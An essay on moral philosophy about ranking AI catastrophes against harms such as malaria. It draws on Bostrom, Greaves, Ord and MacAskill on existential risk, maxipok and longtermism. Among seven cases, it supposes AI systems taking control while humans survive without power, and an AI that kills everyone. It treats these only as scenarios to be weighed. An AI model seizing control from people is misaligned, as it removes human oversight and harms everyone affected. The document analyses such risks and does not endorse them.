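# Ranking AI catastrophes against other harms by their effect on humanity's long-run potential

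## Scope, severity, permanence and probability

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harms that differ greatly in size and kind. Fraudsters use it to imitate voices and documents, and employers, lenders and public agencies use it to make decisions that may discriminate. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, describes three routes to much larger disasters: people may fight more destructive wars with AI, AI may speed up dangerous work in fields such as biotechnology, and people may lose control of systems that plan better than they do. Many leading researchers think such outcomes are highly unlikely, but others signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

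Whoever spends money or attention on one of these dangers cannot spend it on another, or on an old one such as malaria, so some ranking is unavoidable even when nobody writes it down. One way to rank them is by their effect on humanity's long-run potential, that is, the range of good futures still open to humanity and its descendants. The approach comes mostly from moral philosophy, and plenty of people who study the harms of AI reject it. Seven cases bring out where the parties disagree:

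- A: AI-enabled fraud and discriminatory decisions that harm millions of people a year.
- B: A year's deaths from malaria.
- C: An AI-assisted pandemic that kills 100 million people.
- D: A catastrophe that kills 99% of people.
- E: A permanent worldwide dictatorship that uses AI to hold power.
- F: AI systems take control, and humans survive without power.
- G: Human extinction, whether AI or an asteroid causes it.

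### Bostrom's grid

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) described the magnitude of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which he classed as personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly the risk would affect each member of the group. A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills or irreversibly cripples them.

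Bostrom sorted risks into six categories by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. His local examples are a recession in one country, which is endurable, and a genocide, which is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. He called risks that are both global and terminal "existential risks."

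Bostrom uses "terminal" and "endurable" in slightly different senses from their everyday ones. He classes both a lifetime prison sentence and the permanent enslavement of a people as terminal. A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that the same Reich could be terminal for the groups it persecuted, so one event can belong in two cells, depending on whom it is assessed for.

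The third dimension is probability, here meaning the best estimate people can make on present evidence. Bostrom holds that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is fairly likely and if human action can make it much more or less likely. The second condition matters for priorities, since there is no reason to spend money on preventing a disaster that nobody can influence.

Eleven years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divided the grid more finely. Severity, his new word for intensity, runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Scope has five levels because he added trans-generational harms, which affect numerous generations, and pan-generational harms, which affect all or almost all future generations. Existential risks are those whose harm would be both crushing and pan-generational. Bostrom noted that both scales could extend further,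 for example to conditions much worse than death, but he did not explore this.

The 2002 scheme included permanence, meaning how long a loss lasts, in the term "terminal", and the 2013 revision moved much of it into scope. Neither version gives permanence its own axis. A separate axis is useful because cases D and E differ in permanence. D kills nearly everyone, but the survivors' descendants might rebuild within centuries or millennia, while E might kill relatively few people and never end.

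A global catastrophe, unlike an existential one, is defined by serious worldwide damage, whether or not humanity can recover. There is no agreed threshold. Baum (2009), reviewing a book on the subject that Bostrom co-edited, gives the editors' figure as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the Global Challenges Foundation requires the loss of 10% of the world's population, which today would be about 800 million people. Case C is well above the first threshold and far below the second. Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from 17.4 million to 100 million, so C would match the highest estimate, but in a population several times larger.

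### Why extinction is not the whole of it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of long-run human potential. Bostrom divides such events into four classes using the idea of "technological maturity", which is roughly as much productive power and control over nature as anyone could feasibly achieve. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it (which he calls permanent stagnation), reach it in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed, or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them.

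Humanity can lose most of its long-run potential without going extinct. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, illustrate this with a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to rule out any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano prevents agriculture for decades and everybody dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage was done when the regime became inescapable. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also mentions a war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, and a change of climate that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the earth can support.

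Extinction is not sufficient for a catastrophe either. Physics guarantees that humanity will end at some point, and if it lasts as long as the universe allows, its end is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, so only premature extinction is relevant. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species, or another kind of being replaced it, Greaves sees no necessary loss from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the intelligence and the capacity for well-being that make humans matter. She and Bostrom therefore use "humanity" broadly to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth (Greaves adds that it must be sentient).

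Some philosophers doubt that even premature extinction, in this broad sense, would be very bad. Some of them hold the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Others give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, or point to what humans do to animals. Bostrom counts all premature extinction as existential catastrophe by definition, but allows that certain instances would be relatively benign on some theories of value.

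### Potential or expected value

The definition refers to lost potential, but it is not obvious how to measure that. The main alternative is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme is certain to save 1,000 lives, while another, at the same cost, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing case C and otherwise achieves nothing. The second has an expected value of 0.0001 × 100,000,000, or 10,000 lives, ten times that of the first. If the true chance is one in a million, its expected value falls to 100 lives and the ranking reverses. Much of the debate over AI involves this kind of comparison, with far larger stakes and far less certain probabilities.

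Greaves asks whether an existential catastrophe destroys potential or expected value. The simplest reading of "potential" is the value of the best future that remains possible. She tests this reading on a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost hardly any potential, even though the expected value of its future has collapsed.

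Some invented numbers make the gap visible. Let the future be worth 100 in expectation before the takeover, and let immediate, painless extinction be worth 0. If endless life under the regime is also worth 0 and escape restores the full 100, the future after the takeover is worth 0.01 × 100, which is 1. Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe, put in words, is whether

(value now − value if the event happens) > α × (value now − value if humanity went extinct at once),

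where α is some large fraction; she mentions 90% and 50% as reasonable choices. With α at 90% the takeover passes, since 99 is greater than 90. The same sum shows how much depends on an optimistic view of the future. If the future were worth −50 in expectation, because it held more misery than happiness, extinction itself would fail the test. Greaves accepts this, and says that people who do not think extinction enormously bad would need another benchmark.

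A defender of "potential" might reply that it means how well things could go if humanity acted as wisely as possible. Greaves thinks this definition excludes cases that should count, because a locked-in dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely when nobody expects humanity to follow the best course. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to the same thing as expected value. That seems right for the escape-hatch case, but it turns a judgement about which futures are open into a judgement about how probable they are, and people disagree even more about the probabilities.

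Greaves would also require the loss of expected value to be permanent, to exclude unrealistic cases. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment, after which things return to normal. The loss could equal that of extinction, but it would not continue. Her preferred definition is the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

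Case E becomes more complicated if AI has made a dictatorship permanent but only its inner circle knows, while everyone else reasonably hopes for its fall. If people later discover the truth, their estimate of the future will drop sharply. Greaves wants to count the takeover as the catastrophe and the discovery only as evidence of it. She therefore judges an event by what it would bring about if it happened, and discovering that a regime is permanent does not make it so.

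The term "existential catastrophe" also covers losses of different sizes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who also define it by the share of expected value lost, observe that entering a nearly inescapable regime and later losing the last hope of escape would be two existential catastrophes. In the invented numbers above, the first is a loss of 99 and the second a loss of 1.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument for giving permanence so much weight is older than any of these definitions. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. All agree that each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, a claim that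 psychologists have since tested in surveys. He himself believed that the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater.

Parfit argues that going from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone is a greater loss than going from peace to the 99% war, because extinction also ends humanity's future. If one counts only the people who die in the war, the reverse is true. In a population of 8 billion, the 99% war kills about 7.9 billion people, and extinction kills about 80 million more. But civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If the whole possible history were a day, with 10,000 years behind us and a billion ahead, about nine-tenths of a second would have passed. The last 80 million people are the only ones who can bring about the rest of that history.

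This argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the survivors recover. If they never do, the war that kills 99% has already destroyed most of humanity's future, and the further loss from killing everyone is smaller. The second is that it is a loss when lives that would otherwise have been lived never begin, which the person-affecting view denies. Bostrom explicitly makes the second assumption for the sake of argument, taking a life of a given quality and length to have the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. This leads him to maxipok, the rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

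### Where the seven cases fall

On Bostrom's 2013 scales the cases fall roughly as follows.

| Case | Scope | Severity | Permanence | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fraud and discrimination | Local, in many places | Endurable for most victims | Mostly reversible | No |
| B: a year of malaria | Local | Crushing for those who die | Final for them, not for humanity | No |
| C: pandemic, 100 million dead | Global | Crushing for the dead, endurable for most others | Humanity recovers | No |
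| D: 99% dead | Global or pan-generational | Crushing | Unknown | Only without recovery |
| E: permanent dictatorship | Pan-generational | Depends on the regime | Permanent by description | Usually yes |
| F: AI in control, humans alive | Pan-generational if control lasts | Disputed | Probably lasting | Disputed |
| G: extinction | Pan-generational | Crushing | Permanent | Yes, with a doubt about successors |

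The first rows are less settled than they look, because A and B recur and the rows depend on what counts as a single event. At half a million deaths a year, malaria would reach the 10 million deaths of a global catastrophe in twenty years, though no single year would qualify.

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that survivors of D might be unable to rebuild because their ancestors had used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract, though rebuilding would be easier if plenty of technical knowledge survived. He informally judged a permanent failure to recover to be much less probable than outright extinction. On that estimate, D is most likely a global catastrophe and not an existential one.

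E is permanent by definition, which leaves open whether any real regime could be. Its severity is less clear. Bostrom's "crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, but a stable world government might keep its subjects about as comfortable as people are now while preventing anything better. He would still class this as existential, as permanent stagnation or a flawed future. That classification compares people's lives with the lives they could have had, so someone who measures severity by the lives people actually lead will rate E as less severe.

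People disagree more deeply about F. In 2002 Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals among the existential risks. His 2013 paper describes in detail a version in which machines replace biological minds but have no conscious experience, so the future is rich but nobody is there to experience it. Greaves notes that even AI without feelings might go on to create large numbers of beings whose lives go very well, in which case its takeover need not be an existential catastrophe. F's rank therefore depends on what happens to the humans, what the AI systems do with their power, and whose welfare counts.

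The two versions of G raise the same issue. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no successor at first. Bostrom thinks another intelligent species could conceivably evolve while the earth remains habitable, but that this is far from certain, and less likely if the great apes died too. An AI that killed everyone would itself have originated on earth and might be intelligent, so a strict reader could say that Earth-originating intelligent life had survived. Bostrom answers that the successor must also have qualities that give us reason to value it.

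ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that some scholars doubt that even an asteroid ten kilometres across, the size of the one that probably ended the dinosaurs, would kill every human. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and he cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact by one that size in the coming century. Extinction by asteroid must be less probable than that, because humanity could survive many such impacts. Estimates of the probability of extinction by AI rest on judgement, since there is no comparable catalogue of objects to count.

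## The view that avoiding permanent loss comes first

One view ranks existential catastrophe ahead of nearly every other harm. Bostrom made the best-known argument for this view. Greaves and two other philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, have defended versions of it, partly with arguments he did not use. All four think the future could contain so much more than the present that losing it would be worse than almost any disaster from which humanity recovers, though none of them considers malaria a minor harm.

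### Why delay is costly and extinction far worse

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by arguing that each year of delay before an advanced civilisation spreads through space means a loss of potential worthwhile lives, because stars are burning fuel that could support them. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own.

He took the supercluster to contain about ten trillion (10^13) stars. On one estimate, a planet-sized computer powered by a single star could perform 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs at most about 10^17. Each star could then power 10^25 simulated minds, and all the stars together 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay would prevent roughly 10^38 lives, or 10^29 for every second. Bostrom also gave a lower figure for readers who doubt that software could live a human life.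 If an average star supported ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10^23, and each second of delay would still prevent more than ten trillion lives.

He did not think the exact numbers mattered. He assumed that the lives would be worth living, which he considered a modest assumption. Most people think typical lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could presumably make lives at least as good.

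Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, although the argument so far seems to favor speed. An existential catastrophe would remove the future that a delay would only postpone. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If value accrues evenly over a usable period of a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total, which is also the expected loss from one extra percentage point of existential risk. The break-even delay grows in proportion to the usable period, which is why Bostrom could say that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of *over* 10 million years.

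On the same assumptions, holding back a dangerous technology for ten years loses ten parts in a billion of the future. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one millionth of a percentage point, provided it does not raise some other risk in the meantime. Bostrom argued that a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being whoever enjoys it, should make reducing existential risk priority "number one, two, three and four". He coined his title phrase, "astronomical waste", for the loss from delayed expansion into space, but later writers have often used it for the loss from failing to expand, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes.

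The argument does not require utilitarianism. It works for anyone who values friendship, noble character or beauty, as long as they don't count a good life for less because many others exist or because it comes later. Bostrom thought that even these two conditions could be relaxed somewhat, but he may have gone too far on the second. If each year counts 0.1% less than the year before, a steady stream of value that lasts forever is worth only about as much as 1,000 years of it without discounting, which is not astronomical. His conclusion can still hold if discounting tapers off, but not if the annual rate is constant, even if it is low.

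### The numbers behind the claim

In 2013 Bostrom gave three estimates of how much life the future could hold, and called the two larger ones lower bounds.

| Kind of life | Main assumptions | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | Earth stays habitable for another billion years and sustains at least a billion people at a time | 10^16 lives of normal length |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | For every 1,000 stars there is one planet where a billion people can live for a billion years | 10^34 years of life, or about 10^32 lives of a century each |
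| Human minds running on computers | Each star powers 10^42 operations a second, a brain needs 10^17, stars last 5 billion years on average and no new ones form | 10^54 years of experience, or about 10^52 lives |

The first estimate is easy to check. A billion people for a billion years makes 10^18 years of life, and at a century each that is 10^16 lives. Bostrom used this figure, the smallest of the three, for his most quoted claim, which concerns a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point:

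one millionth of one percentage point = 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8

10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

The result is 100 million lives. By this reckoning, a project with a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction does as much good as one that is certain to save 100 million people.

Bostrom moves quickly from what the future could hold to what it would hold on average. Humanity might avoid catastrophe this century but die out in the next, in which case very few of the 10^16 lives would follow. The average therefore depends a good deal on how much danger remains after this century. He can reply that the larger estimates also belong in the average. A one-in-a-million chance that the second row is right adds 10^26 lives, ten billion times the first row's total.

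Bostrom also used the third row to argue that even a tiny reduction in existential risk would be valuable. He supposed that the figure of 10^52 lives had only a 1% chance of being correct, and put the value of reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10^20. His own inputs give a larger result, since 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 is 10^30. The gap doesn't affect his argument, but it shows how hard it is to notice an error of a factor of ten billion in numbers this large. He did not claim to have settled whether anyone should act on such small chances. In a note, he listed extremely small probabilities and infinite values among the unresolved problems for theories that add up value.

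The argument also affects how to value ordinary good works. Bostrom suggested that if somebody saved a billion lives, the effect on existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. This strange result makes the ranking harder to use, because hardly anybody knows whether saving a billion people would raise or lower the risk.

### Maxipok

These calculations led Bostrom to maxipok, the principle of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe. He meant it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He wrote that it has no absolute validity, because there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He defended it largely on practical grounds, because impersonal altruism is scarce and he did not want people to use it on projects that feel good but achieve little.

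Maxipok differs from maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, so the worst case is always that everyone is about to die, and under maximin people should simply enjoy the time they have left. Maxipok is instead a principle for reducing the probability of catastrophe.

This view also does not favour stopping technology for good, since permanent stagnation is itself an existential catastrophe. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which would be stable on the launch pad or in space but cannot stay where it is. If the crew save fuel by barely hovering, they only delay the crash. Bostrom wants a path likely to reach technological maturity in good condition, and he admits that nobody has worked out which path that is. On this view, a long delay therefore does little harm, but a permanent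 ban could be disastrous.

He also foresaw that people could exploit talk of speculative dangers to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties, which could easily increase existential risk overall. A world government strong enough to monitor everyone for dangerous inventions might prevent case G but bring about case E.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes maxipok, which treats all OK outcomes alike, however much better some may be than others. Even people who accept the goal of maximizing the probability of an OK outcome can't use the rule to tell which of two policies makes one more likely.

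### Grounds that do not depend on adding up lives

Ord tried to stop the view from relying on enormous sums. His book *The Precipice* (2020) appeals to the size of the future and to the suffering of the people alive when a catastrophe strikes, but it also gives three other grounds.

The first is a duty to the past. About 10,000 generations, perhaps 100 billion people, built up the knowledge, institutions and traditions that people now live by. Nobody can give them anything in return, but the living can pass on what they received and continue projects that no single generation could finish, such as building a just society. An existential catastrophe would end this, and would also destroy what people have reason to cherish for its own sake, including every poem in every language.

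Ord's second ground is virtue. He treats humanity over all its generations as a single agent with its own character, which would show a gross lack of patience and prudence if it gambled its whole future for a short-term gain. Ord leaves open how literally to take this, in a passage that Sandberg (2025) quotes in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*. Civilisational virtues might matter morally in themselves, or they might just be a useful way to diagnose weaknesses and suggest remedies. The second reading is easier to accept, but it only helps people who already want to avoid extinction and gives no independent reason to avoid it.

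The third is cosmic significance. If there is no other intelligent life in the universe, only humans and their successors can come to understand it or deliberately shape any part of it towards what is good or just.

Bostrom had collected similar considerations in 2013. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to the human future as a vast shared project that includes science, the arts and the hope of a more just society. Bostrom added that most people now alive would plausibly support reducing existential risk if they deliberated about it, and that anyone committed to democracy should then support it too. He also cited a dissenter, James Lenman, who has argued that it hardly matters when humankind dies out, so long as it is not too soon.

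Ord's grounds give more people a reason to accept the view, but they support a weaker version of it. Someone who accepts a duty to the past has a strong reason to prevent extinction, but the duty doesn't determine how much a given reduction in risk is worth in lives. Only the expected-value calculations imply that reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point outweighs saving a million lives. Ord's grounds make extinction one of the worst things that could happen, which may be enough for most practical purposes, since few people ever have to choose between saving a million lives for certain and making extinction very slightly less likely.

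### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, extend the claim from catastrophes to all effects on the far future. Like Parfit, they begin with how early in history we may be, but one of their estimates is much more cautious than his. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, more than 200,000 years remain, and the 5,000 years of recorded history would put us about 2% of the way through human history.

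In *Summary*, a short account of their paper, Thornley separates two claims. Axiological strong longtermism holds that far-future effects are the most important part of what makes our actions better or worse. Deontic strong longtermism is about what we should do. A person could accept the first and reject the second by holding that people may favour their own families and projects even when something else would do more good.

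Greaves and MacAskill argue that neither claim depends on total utilitarianism. They argue that the claim about value survives plausible changes in population ethics, in how one weighs different people's interests and in decision theory, and that non-consequentialists, who do not judge acts by their results alone, should accept a version of the claim about duty. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) reason that we are morally required to make longtermist efforts because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Many moral theories include a duty with this structure, such as the duty to pull a drowning child from a shallow pond. A theory that forbids lying or killing regardless of the results can also accept the duty, as long as the effort involves neither.

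MacAskill and colleagues list four kinds of effort: reducing the risk of extinction, preventing climate change, guiding the development of AI, and investing money for later use. Only the first is mainly about whether future people exist. The others also affect how well those people live, so someone who cares little about the number of future people might still accept much of the programme.

It is less clear how far the conclusion extends. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that many longtermists believe more than the standard arguments establish. The arguments support a minimal form of longtermism, on which additional money does the most good when spent on a few neglected dangers. The expansive form adds that effects on the far future should determine nearly every choice, even after society has invested heavily in protecting it. They reach no firm conclusion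 about whether to accept the expansive form.

### People who never exist

One objection is that if humanity dies out, the 10^16 people never exist, so nobody is there to suffer the loss and it is hard to see how anyone could wrong them. The objection is older than this literature. Thomas Moynihan, writing in Tank, recounts an exchange in which Bertrand Russell suggested that we have duties to the unborn. The philosopher Sidney Hook answered that this made it sound as if millions of souls were waiting for their turn, a theology he did not share, and added that such souls might perhaps "become embodied elsewhere". Moynihan thinks that excusing ourselves with the hope that whatever we destroy will reappear on another planet is closer to theology than the duty is.

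Defenders of the view can reply more directly by agreeing that a person who never exists has no complaint. Bostrom's argument is that a future full of worthwhile lives is better than an empty one, and this can be true even if the empty one wrongs nobody. But this reply will not persuade people who hold the person-affecting view, because they deny that a future can be worse if it wrongs nobody.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom therefore granted the objection for the sake of argument, supposing that the person-affecting view is right and that nobody now alive will live to see humanity spread through space. Sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote, or 240 billion years in all. He placed this loss in the same broad range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would be very important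 but would not dominate all other causes, and where to give would depend on where one could help most.

Bostrom then questioned the second supposition. Medicine might halt ageing, or technology might advance very fast, within the lifetimes of people already born. Forecasts of technology have such a poor record that he thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. Anyone who survived might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded abilities, and even a 1% chance of that could be worth an astronomical amount. This assumes that a person keeps benefiting from more life and more resources without sharply diminishing returns. Bostrom admitted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, but he saw no reason why longer life and greater mental powers had to follow the same pattern.

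On this reply, avoiding extinction remains important, but the best policy changes. People now alive must survive long enough to benefit, so someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age while they wait. This makes speed valuable again. A total utilitarian would see almost no loss in a ten-year delay, but on a person-affecting view the delay could deprive hundreds of millions of people of their only chance to benefit.

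Bostrom's later answer appeals to doubt about ethics itself. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, and if so there is great value in keeping humanity alive and able to find out. Anyone unsure whether unlived lives count therefore has a reason to avoid a step that would make the question pointless. This argument does not apply to someone who is certain that they do not count, but certainty in population ethics is difficult to defend.

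### Where the seven cases fall

If each event were certain to happen, G would rank first on this view, with E and F close behind in most versions, then D, then C, and A and B far below. The order in which to prioritize work on them can be different, because it also depends on how likely each event is and how much anyone can do about it. An asteroid that killed everyone would destroy roughly the same future as an AI that did, but Ord puts existential risk over the coming century at about one in six and attributes almost none of it to natural events such as asteroids.

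The two versions of G may not be quite equal even as outcomes. In a note, Bostrom mentions a class of risks with "cosmic scope", which would also prevent intelligent life from arising elsewhere in the part of the universe we could affect. An AI that spread from star to star might do that, while an asteroid could not, although the AI might also create a civilisation worth having.

E ranks high because it is permanent, whatever its death toll. Ord calls such a future a "world in chains" and thinks it has much in common with extinction, since only a narrow range of terrible futures would remain. If its subjects lived in lasting misery, E could be worse than G.

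The view ranks A and B low because humanity recovers from them, and it would normally put B above A because B does more direct harm. But their side effects could matter more than their direct harm. Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that would not end humanity's prospects by itself but would leave it more exposed to threats that could. Fraud that destroyed trust in every document and voice might be one. In case C, even a tiny chance of permanent collapse could outweigh the direct deaths. If a pandemic that killed 100 million people had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a collapse from which humanity never recovered, and 10^16 lives were at stake, the expected loss from that collapse would be 10 billion lives, a hundred times the deaths from the disease.

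The view departs furthest from a count of deaths when it compares D and F. D kills about 7.9 billion people, and F, as described, need not kill anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the survivors of D have a 99% chance of rebuilding. The expected loss of future lives is then 1% of 10^16, or 10^14, and the 7.9 billion deaths add less than one part in 10,000 to it. If there is an even chance that the AI systems in F use their power in a way that leaves the future almost worthless, the expected loss is 5 × 10^15 lives, fifty times as great. F would still rank above D if that chance were only 2%. F ranks higher whenever the share of the future it can be expected to destroy is larger than the chance that D's survivors never recover. D would be worse if the AI systems were likely to build a flourishing civilisation of their own, or if rebuilding after D were much harder than Bostrom supposed.

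## The view that lasting changes short of catastrophe count too

If extinction is so bad because the future is so large, a change that makes the whole future slightly worse must be very bad too. Permanently losing 5% of the future's value is as bad, in expectation, as a 5% chance of losing all of it. The philosopher Nick Beckstead made an early version of this argument in 2013, in his doctoral thesis and in an essay that proposed an adjustment to Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste. Beckstead held that the general path along which our descendants develop matters most, and that avoiding catastrophe is only one way to improve it.

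Philosophers use the term "trajectory change" for a lasting change in how good the future is that falls short of existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued that such changes are important in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which the research group Forethought published in January 2026. They still think reducing existential risk is important, but they believe other work can do as much good and that following maxipok strictly will sometimes do harm.

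### Two parts of an action's value

The Forethought paper compares each action with a baseline in which somebody simply wastes the time or money in question. If an existential catastrophe counts as zero, the extra value of an action x is

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

Here P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if somebody takes action x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe follows. P_b and K_b are the corresponding quantities under the baseline b. The whole expression equals P_xK_x − P_bK_b, the expected value with the action minus the expected value without it. Adding and subtracting P_xK_b splits this difference into two terms. The first, (P_x − P_b)K_b, is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, P_x(K_x − K_b), is its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing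 how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe.

*Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of the paper, illustrates the conflict with a world in which terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0, but it would also lock in authoritarian control, which would make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. If the value of surviving without such a government is 1, the existential impact of creating it is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04, so creating the government makes things worse. Someone who follows maxipok would create it anyway, because only the +0.01 comes from a change in the chance of an OK outcome.

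The result depends on the 5% loss lasting as long as humanity does. Suppose the future is a million years long and the government collapses after 1,000 years. Even if the government halved the value of every year it ruled, humanity would lose only 0.05% of the future's total value, and removing a 1% risk of extinction would easily justify that loss.

One invented case cannot refute a rule of thumb, so MacAskill and Assadi argue against a more careful version of maxipok. Under this version, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk.

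### Are futures all or nothing?

This version of maxipok would be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this all-or-nothing assumption "Dichotomy" and add that it must hold whatever people do. If it does, a small improvement to a near-worthless future gains hardly anything, as does any improvement to a near-best one. Large gains come only from making near-best futures more likely.

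There are serious arguments for the assumption, although it seems wrong at first because a dictator with permanent power could aim at anything from the greatest good to the greatest evil. One argument, suggested by Bostrom, is that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. Forethought's paper compares this to a planet's gravity capturing whatever comes close enough. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might later achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments because they could change his goals.

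A subtler version of the convergence argument relies on wealth. Suppose people get less satisfaction from each extra unit they spend on themselves, but the same satisfaction from every unit they spend on doing good. For example, let total satisfaction be 1,000 ln(x) + y, where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on doing good. An extra unit of x adds about 1,000/x, which falls below 1 once x passes 1,000. Somebody with a million units would therefore spend 1,000 on themselves and the other 999,000 on doing good. Our much richer descendants might behave in the same way. However, some selfish desires don't fade with wealth, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect stars. People who spend generously on doing good may also be wrong about what is good. They might, for instance, fill their galaxies with temples to a god.

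Another argument for the assumption is that value has an upper limit, and that any decent civilisation would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, at peace, with the Earth restored to a natural paradise. They would not give up a guarantee of this future for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That suggests the imagined future already achieves a good part of what is possible. A theory can produce this result by adding up everyone's well-being and having value rise more and more slowly towards a limit as the total grows.

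The limit would have to be at a convenient height, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it but high enough that humanity has not done so already. Such a theory also makes the value of helping somebody today depend on how well people lived in ancient societies, or on whether happy aliens exist, because these facts determine how far along the curve the world already is. If there are very many aliens, nothing people do can change the total much, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so the limit would have little effect on decisions. Suffering is also a problem for the theory, because it seems to have no matching lower limit.

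A third argument, which needs neither convergence nor a ceiling, assumes that the best use of matter and energy, whatever it turns out to be, produces far more value than almost anything else a civilisation is likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is whatever physical process yields the most pleasure per joule. In their precise version of the claim, other worthwhile uses of resources would yield on average less than a thousandth as much value as near-best ones. Nearly all futures without valorium would then be almost worthless by comparison.

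Human experience gives mixed evidence on whether the best possible experiences are far better than the best we know. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a survey that Forethought's paper cites, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether anyone should exchange ten years as good as the best moments of their life for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. If the exchange looks bad or doubtful, we probably don't believe that the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than the best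 we know. However, evolution did not shape humans for happiness, and other minds might have much better experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

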